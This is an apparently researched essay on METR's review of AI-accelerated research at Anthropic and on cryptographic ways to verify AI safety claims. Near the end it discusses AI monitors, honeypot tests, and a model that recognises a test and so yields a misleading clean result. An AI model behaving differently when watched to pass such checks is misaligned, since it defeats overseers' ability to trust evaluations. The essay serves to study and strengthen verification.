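METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

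In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company's models need not be improving 12 times as fast. Suppose that half the time it takes to improve a model goes on people's work and half on waiting for training runs. If people work 12 times as fast but the runs take as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of only

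$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

METR's central figures also imply that AI alone has not quite doubled the pace. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But if the rate has risen to 3, the same share gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Since METR would not have been surprised by either 2 or 3, its assessment does not settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace, which was the subject of Anthropic's statements.

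### The public and private August reports

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement. Its most concrete tests were becoming saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to register improvement.

METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

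The public statement was therefore true on Anthropic's own best estimate, but it would also have been true if the estimate had been 1.2. A reader who considered every figure between 1 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.5, while Anthropic privately believed the figure was close to 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic could have prevented this by publishing its central estimate, which would have told competitors little about how to go faster.

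The company's next statement was just as imprecise. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Speed-ups of 1.6 and 1.97 would both fit "at least 1.5" and "not yet 2", so readers still could not tell how close Anthropic was to a doubling.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

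METR depends on Anthropic for access, so its agreement that the risk was low should count for less than its criticism of the public report. Anthropic could have redacted anything non-public from METR's review, but it left in this criticism, which made an unflattering comparison based on a private document.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about a hundred pages to Anthropic, which then redacted the public version. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The version below draws on Bot Mutiny's summary of that table and on passages Mowshowitz quotes.

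| Subject | What METR could publish | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Data METR saw | A summary list | The detailed description |
| Pace of progress | Growth in benchmark scores and an overall estimate | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress (better results from the same computing power) |
| Causes | A rough figure for AI's share, with remarks from staff | Figures for each stage of training |
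| Obstacles to further progress | That METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months | The details behind this judgement |
| Future models | A warning that progress could speed up further | Anthropic's forecasts |

METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure what to conclude from it as a whole. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing answer to a survey question as a "no". If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted evidence in November, nobody outside the two organisations could catch it.

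Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still considering the matter.

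His argument is convincing for details of method. If Anthropic has found a cheaper way to train models, a competitor who reads about it can copy it. The argument is less convincing for overall figures. A competitor who learned that AI accounted for 60 per cent of the speed-up, or 90 per cent, would still not know how to achieve the same speed-up, though he might spend more on trying.

Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's interests which way the redactions are likely to mislead. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. But evidence of a greater acceleration might have shown that Anthropic had crossed one of its own safety thresholds.

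McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement adds little support for them, because he and METR were looking at the same company data. The many newspapers that carried the story didn't add any evidence either.

### Checking the benchmark claim

An outsider can check part of METR's finding against public data. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the original index, publishes many models' scores and release dates. Anyone can draw a line through the scores of Anthropic's released models up to October 2025 and see whether later scores rise above it.

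The outsider needs several models, spread over a year or more, because the score for any one model is too uncertain. Epoch gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an uncertainty range from 129.9 to 138.7, which is 8.8 points wide. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year. In a year they would gain 28.5 points at 1.9 times that rate, or 21 points at 1.4 times. The difference of 7.5 points is smaller than the uncertainty range for that single model.

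He also has to decide which models to count. In its work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI selects the data in four ways and fits eight possible trends to each selection. One of the four corrects for the way a company can appear to progress faster just because it releases models more often. If Anthropic's acceleration appeared under only one of these selections, that would count against METR's estimate.

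Outsiders can also check the choice of baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. But Epoch AI found that the top score among all developers began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline period starts. If Anthropic kept up with the leaders during that period, METR was comparing the past year with a time of rapid progress. If public scores show that it fell behind and then caught up, its recent acceleration is less impressive.

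The hardest thing to establish from public data is whether the rate has changed at all. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from earlier in 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR had the unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders can compare the two explanations by waiting. Measure time *t* in years from October 2025, and let *a* be the score at that date. If Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 1.9 times as many, its score is

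$$y = a + 28.5t$$

A single jump of 13.5 points, followed by progress at the old rate, would instead give

$$y = a + 13.5 + 15t$$

Both give a gain of 28.5 points by October 2026. By October 2027, the first gives 57 points and the second 43.5. A result near 43.5 would be strong evidence against a lasting doubling, if the benchmarks were still hard enough to show the difference. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so someone will have to keep adding harder ones.

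### Predictions that could fail

Outsiders may later be able to check some of METR's other conclusions. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, other people can test them. Scores well below those implied by the index would cast doubt on either Anthropic's figures or METR's use of them. But a company often trains a model further and adds safeguards before releasing it, so the public version may differ from the one METR's figures describe. Anthropic could make this test much fairer by saying which released model corresponds to which codename.

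METR also said it had seen no evidence of significant obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, whether a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas. If Anthropic's progress stalled before November 2027 while the company was still trying to advance, that would count against this judgement. But METR said it was not confident, and its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the project, so a stall would not discredit it much. Dario Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and if Anthropic did so deliberately, the prediction would go untested.

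METR's remark that fully autonomous research by AI will play a larger role "soon" is too vague to test. To make it testable, METR would have to name a date and say what share of the research, or which tasks, AI would be doing without human help. Anthropic's staff would still have to report whether the prediction had come true.

### What only insiders can refute

Public benchmark scores cannot show why Anthropic's models improved. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration would be wrong if, for example, teams that stopped using AI for a few months made progress almost as fast as before. Only Anthropic could run this experiment. METR's claim that training compute did not cause the acceleration would be wrong if the company's records showed that training compute had begun to grow faster in late 2025. Outsiders may be able to estimate how much computing power Anthropic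 has, but not how much of it went into each model.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used public information to estimate AI's effect on the output of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled the researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed, and he noted that only he and Claude had checked the mathematics. Anyone can examine his argument. It would fail if AI writes much longer code to do the same job, which somebody with access to the code could measure. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily make the models improve twice as fast.

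Readers have only METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion. On Goldman's grounds they have fair reason to trust METR, which has assessed models for years, takes no fee, reported its own disagreements and has criticised Anthropic before. These are good reasons to believe that METR reported its conclusion honestly, but weaker reasons to believe that the conclusion is right, because METR itself found the evidence hard to interpret.

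A second opinion would therefore be valuable. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including whether it is meeting its safety policy. If that analysis agrees with METR's, it will add little, since both draw on the same records and METR worked closely with Anthropic's specialists. A disagreement would be more informative, especially if Anthropic gave figures that METR could not. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to read the full report. If an independent specialist read all hundred pages and thought the evidence pointed to 1.3 rather than 2, the public would have its first good reason to doubt METR's interpretation of the material Anthropic removed.

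## Proving a claim without disclosing the evidence

Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's report, presumably because they might have helped competitors. By publishing a short code calculated from the text of the forecasts, it could have kept them secret in November 2026 and still let everyone check them a year later. Nobody could have turned the code back into the text, and no other text would have matched it. This technique, which cryptographers call a commitment, is the simplest of several that let outsiders check a claim when they cannot examine the evidence.

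### Sealing a forecast

Suppose an economist wants to put on record whether she expects a certain bank to fail by June, without starting a run on it. She could use prime numbers:

1. She picks two primes. The smaller one ends in 1 if she expects the bank to fail, and in 3 if she expects it to survive.
2. She multiplies them and publishes the result, 8,051.
3. In June she reveals that the primes were 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply them and see that she had forecast survival.

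She cannot switch to the other forecast in June, because every whole number breaks into primes in only one way. A reader could find 83 and 97 in a few minutes by trial and error. If she had used primes hundreds of digits long, she could still have multiplied them easily, but nobody knows how to recover such primes in time with today's computers.

People who want to commit to a whole document normally use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The economist should add a long random number to her file before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who suspects that the file says either "fail" or "survive" can hash both words and see which fingerprint matches.

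Srivastava reports in *I built a cryptographic audit receipt for Claude Mythos* that Anthropic commits in this way to software flaws its Mythos model finds. The company can later prove that it knew about a flaw on a certain date, without having revealed the flaw to attackers before anyone fixed it.

The economist could still cheat by publishing two commitments, one for each outcome, and opening only the right one. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed lists would cover every combination of answers, and a computer can produce them in less than a second. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a perfect list is impressive unless they know how many lists she sealed.

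A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it didn't exist earlier. OpenAI says it finished training Astra before it created one of its tests. A fingerprint of the finished model would have supported the date of the model, but not the later date of the test. To support both, OpenAI could have published the fingerprint and then used the next public lottery draw to select the questions from a very large pool, so that nobody could have known in advance which questions to train Astra on.

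An organisation can also commit to a large set of records and later open only a few. A hospital with a million patient files would fingerprint each one, join the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and continue until one fingerprint remained, which it would publish. To show that a particular file belonged to the set, it would reveal that file and 20 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. An auditor could then choose 250 files at random, and the hospital could not replace a bad file with a good one after hearing her choice. But the commitment would not show whether a file was already false when the hospital fingerprinted it.

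### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Some evidence must stay secret permanently, so its owner can never open the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied the idea to a physical object.

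Suppose a treaty obliges a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. Foreign inspectors want to confirm that the objects it hands over are warheads, not dummies, but the country will not reveal the design. Engineers have worked on devices that measure an object and show only a green or red light. But the inspectors might suspect the country of rigging the light, and the country might worry that the device stores the measurements.

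Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed firing neutrons through the object and counting how many get through at each point. This would normally give a picture of the inside, so the host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think genuine, such as one from a missile on active duty.
2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let about 200 neutrons reach a certain detector, he starts that detector at about 800. If another would receive about 700, he starts it at about 300.
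3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are checking.
4. The same number of neutrons passes through each, and the inspectors read the detectors. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,000.

The random variation in the counts reveals nothing either. Neutron counts follow a pattern called the Poisson distribution, and the host varies the starting counts in the same way. If *T* is the average number of neutrons that get through at some point, and *N* is the target of 1,000, the final count follows

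$$\text{Poisson}(N-T)+\text{Poisson}(T)=\text{Poisson}(N)$$

so *T* has dropped out. An inspector could have produced equally good readings at home by drawing random numbers with an average of 1,000. The real readings therefore can't have taught him anything about the design.

A dishonest host might bring a dummy and load one set of detectors with the dummy's negative. He would pass only if the inspectors put that set behind the dummy, which they do half the time. If they repeat the test ten times with freshly loaded detectors, his chance of passing all ten is 1 in 1,024.

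An honest host also takes a risk, because if he loads a detector wrongly, the picture no longer cancels out and the readings reveal part of the design. The test also shows only that two objects match, so if inspectors had chosen a dummy as their reference, they would pass every matching dummy. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, made it work in a laboratory on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

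### A secret test on a secret model

An AI developer does not want to hand its model to an outside assessor, and the assessor does not want to hand over her test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Its chip holds a secret key for signing statements. An audit would go as follows:

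1. The sealed environment starts up with a program that both sides have already read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, so they can check what is running before they send anything.
2. The developer sends its model and the assessor sends her questions and marking code. Both encrypt what they send so that only the sealed environment can read it.
3. The program runs the test and releases a single overall score.
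4. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
5. Members of the public later use the model inside another sealed environment, which first checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the GPU version. Running the model on general-purpose processors without the sealing would have cost $2.61, and the sealing roughly doubled that because it required a larger machine. The more compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent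 for the less compressed one.

These limits have since become much less of an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that no sealed environment could span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes newer chips that let a sealed environment span up to eight GPUs, at up to 98 per cent of normal speed by the company's own figures.

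Outsiders still have to trust the company that made the chip, and attackers have broken into sealed environments before. In October 2025 American researchers announced that they had extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which AI developers often have, so a neutral party should house the computer. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever manufacturer they trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

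Readers of the public log also can't see the questions. They can tell that a model scored 51.4 per cent on a test with a certain fingerprint, but they need someone who has read the test to tell them whether the test was any good.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians usually publish their evidence in full, but few readers can follow it, as the dispute over the abc conjecture showed. If the author writes a proof in Lean, anyone can download the checking program and run it on the proof without understanding the argument.

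On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, from a model it had not released. Before relying on one of these proofs, an outsider has to ask whether Lean checked the right statement and what the proof assumes, just as with a Lean version of the abc proof. Lean can list a proof's assumptions on request. Definitions need more care, because a mistake can make a theorem empty. For example, if no number fits the definition of a "superprime", Lean will accept a proof that every superprime is even. A specialist can check the statement and definitions much faster than she could check a long proof.

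The manuscripts without Lean proofs give an outsider nothing that he can check himself. OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, and finding these takes specialists, who are unlikely to have time for hundreds of manuscripts at once. He should not assume that they are as reliable as the rest. Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's proofs are correct, and that its developer tries to translate all of them into Lean and succeeds with 60 per cent of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The share of correct proofs among those left over is

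$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.62$$

These figures are invented, but leftovers will be worse than average whenever correct proofs are easier to translate than wrong ones.

Cryptographers also use Lean, because a subtle mistake in a security proof can make a system worthless. One company used Anthropic's Claude to translate into Lean the main theorems behind a new zero-knowledge tool, which rested on thirty pages of unreviewed argument. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, concluded that this gave strong evidence that the theorems followed from their stated assumptions, but was no substitute for peer review. Reviewers still have to check whether the assumptions hold for the real system.

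### Proving which model answered

Someone who types a question into a chatbot cannot tell whether the answer came from the advertised model or a cheaper one. An assessor has a similar problem, because the model she tested may not be the one the public later gets. A developer could settle both doubts by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which would work without a trusted chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks that most such systems share. In outline:

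1. The developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and publishes their fingerprint.
2. It runs the model on the question, using whole numbers only, and commits to the intermediate results.
3. It turns each operation into equations that these results must satisfy. Many of them say that a sum with a huge number of terms comes to a certain value.
4. It breaks each sum down into a series of short formulas, and a checker tests each formula at a randomly chosen number. In practice the developer usually derives these numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so that anyone can check the proof later.

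A single random number is enough to expose nearly any false formula. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so if there are *p* numbers to choose from, a false one passes with a probability of at most 2/*p*. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, and a cheat therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2n}{p}$$

For a sum of a billion terms, *n* is about 30. Some systems use a *p* of about 2²⁵⁶, which makes the probability less than one in 10⁷⁵.

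Checking such a proof takes seconds, but producing it takes far more work than running the model, because the developer has to account for every intermediate result and the calculations use large whole numbers that AI chips were not designed for. Until recently, the extra work ruled the method out for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describe how much Anthropic's FlashProve, released in early November 2026, has sped up producing proofs. The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. The tests differed in hardware and in what they covered, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

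| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours, according to Anthropic |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second, according to the company, which has not published its code |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second |

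FlashProve runs on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU. Preparing each model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

Proving every answer would hardly be practical with that much computation, but customers could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a developer secretly sends 1 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. If a customer demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one came from the cheaper model. At 1,024 tokens each, the proofs would take about 47 minutes on one H100.

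This plan has a practical flaw at present, because FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services normally use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary decimal arithmetic matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A developer therefore can't serve its usual model and prove the answers afterwards. It has to serve the whole-number version to everyone or persuade customers to accept answers that deviate within set limits, which would also leave more room for cheating.

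The prototype has other limits. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, much less than a normal conversation, and works only with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Customers also need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the company they are checking, perhaps the assessor who tested the model.

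Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but Help Net Security notes that the proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system. Other researchers are working on proofs for longer texts. *Sable* (2026) reports a proof covering about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds. It does not yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so a developer with secret weights could not safely use it.

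Customers who can accept less certainty have much cheaper options. MATS, a research training programme, lists a statistical method that compares fingerprints of a model's internal activity. The method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly using only two tokens of output.

### Which safety claims could a developer prove today?

Commitments, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can together show that a particular calculation, run on a particular model and data, gave a particular result. Most of what readers want to know about safety goes beyond this. The table applies the techniques to six claims from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, assuming Astra fits on the sealed hardware now available.

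| OpenAI's claim | What it could prove now | What readers would still have to judge or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench | The score, by running the test in a sealed environment | Whether HealthBench measures good medical advice |
| It finished training before it created a certain test | The order of events, with a commitment and a lottery draw | Whether it had trained Astra on similar questions |
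| Astra never attacked the honeypot | The result, if the whole testing system ran in a sealed environment | Whether Astra recognised the trap |
| The monitor flagged Astra 34 times in 54,218 tasks | The count, with a commitment to the tasks and a sealed run of the monitor | Whether the tasks were typical and the monitor missed anything |
| It put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought | Very little | Whether the statement is true |
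| It could safely release Astra with stronger safeguards | Nothing | How much risk is acceptable |

The honeypot result shows why a proven score may be a poor measure of danger. A model that recognises a test in OpenAI's offices could recognise it in a sealed environment too, and the chip would sign the misleading result. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include among their research priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which implies that nobody can yet count on having them.

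A developer could also prove that it tested one model while its staff used another. Provable inference would let a customer confirm that his own answers came from the tested model, but not that other people's did. Proofs about safeguards have a similar limit. Sahara AI, working with researchers at the University of Southern California, developed a way to prove that a named safety filter ran before a model's response. Such a proof does not show that the filter works, or that it ran for other users.

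To find out whether a developer had left anything out, outsiders would need a record of everything its computers did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* outlines a device that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a group of AI computers. An inspector could then ask the developer to account for any part of the traffic. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The record would cover only the computers connected to the device, so inspectors would also have to make sure the developer had no others.

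Claims about training are the hardest to prove cryptographically. Xia and colleagues report that one system can prove a single step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a small add-on to a finished model, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The proof takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), avoids this slowdown by proving how well the finished model does on data that an auditor chooses, whatever happened during training. That would not help with OpenAI's claim about Astra's chain of thought, which depends on what the company rewarded during training. For now, an assessor who can read the training records is a better check on that claim than any cryptographic proof.
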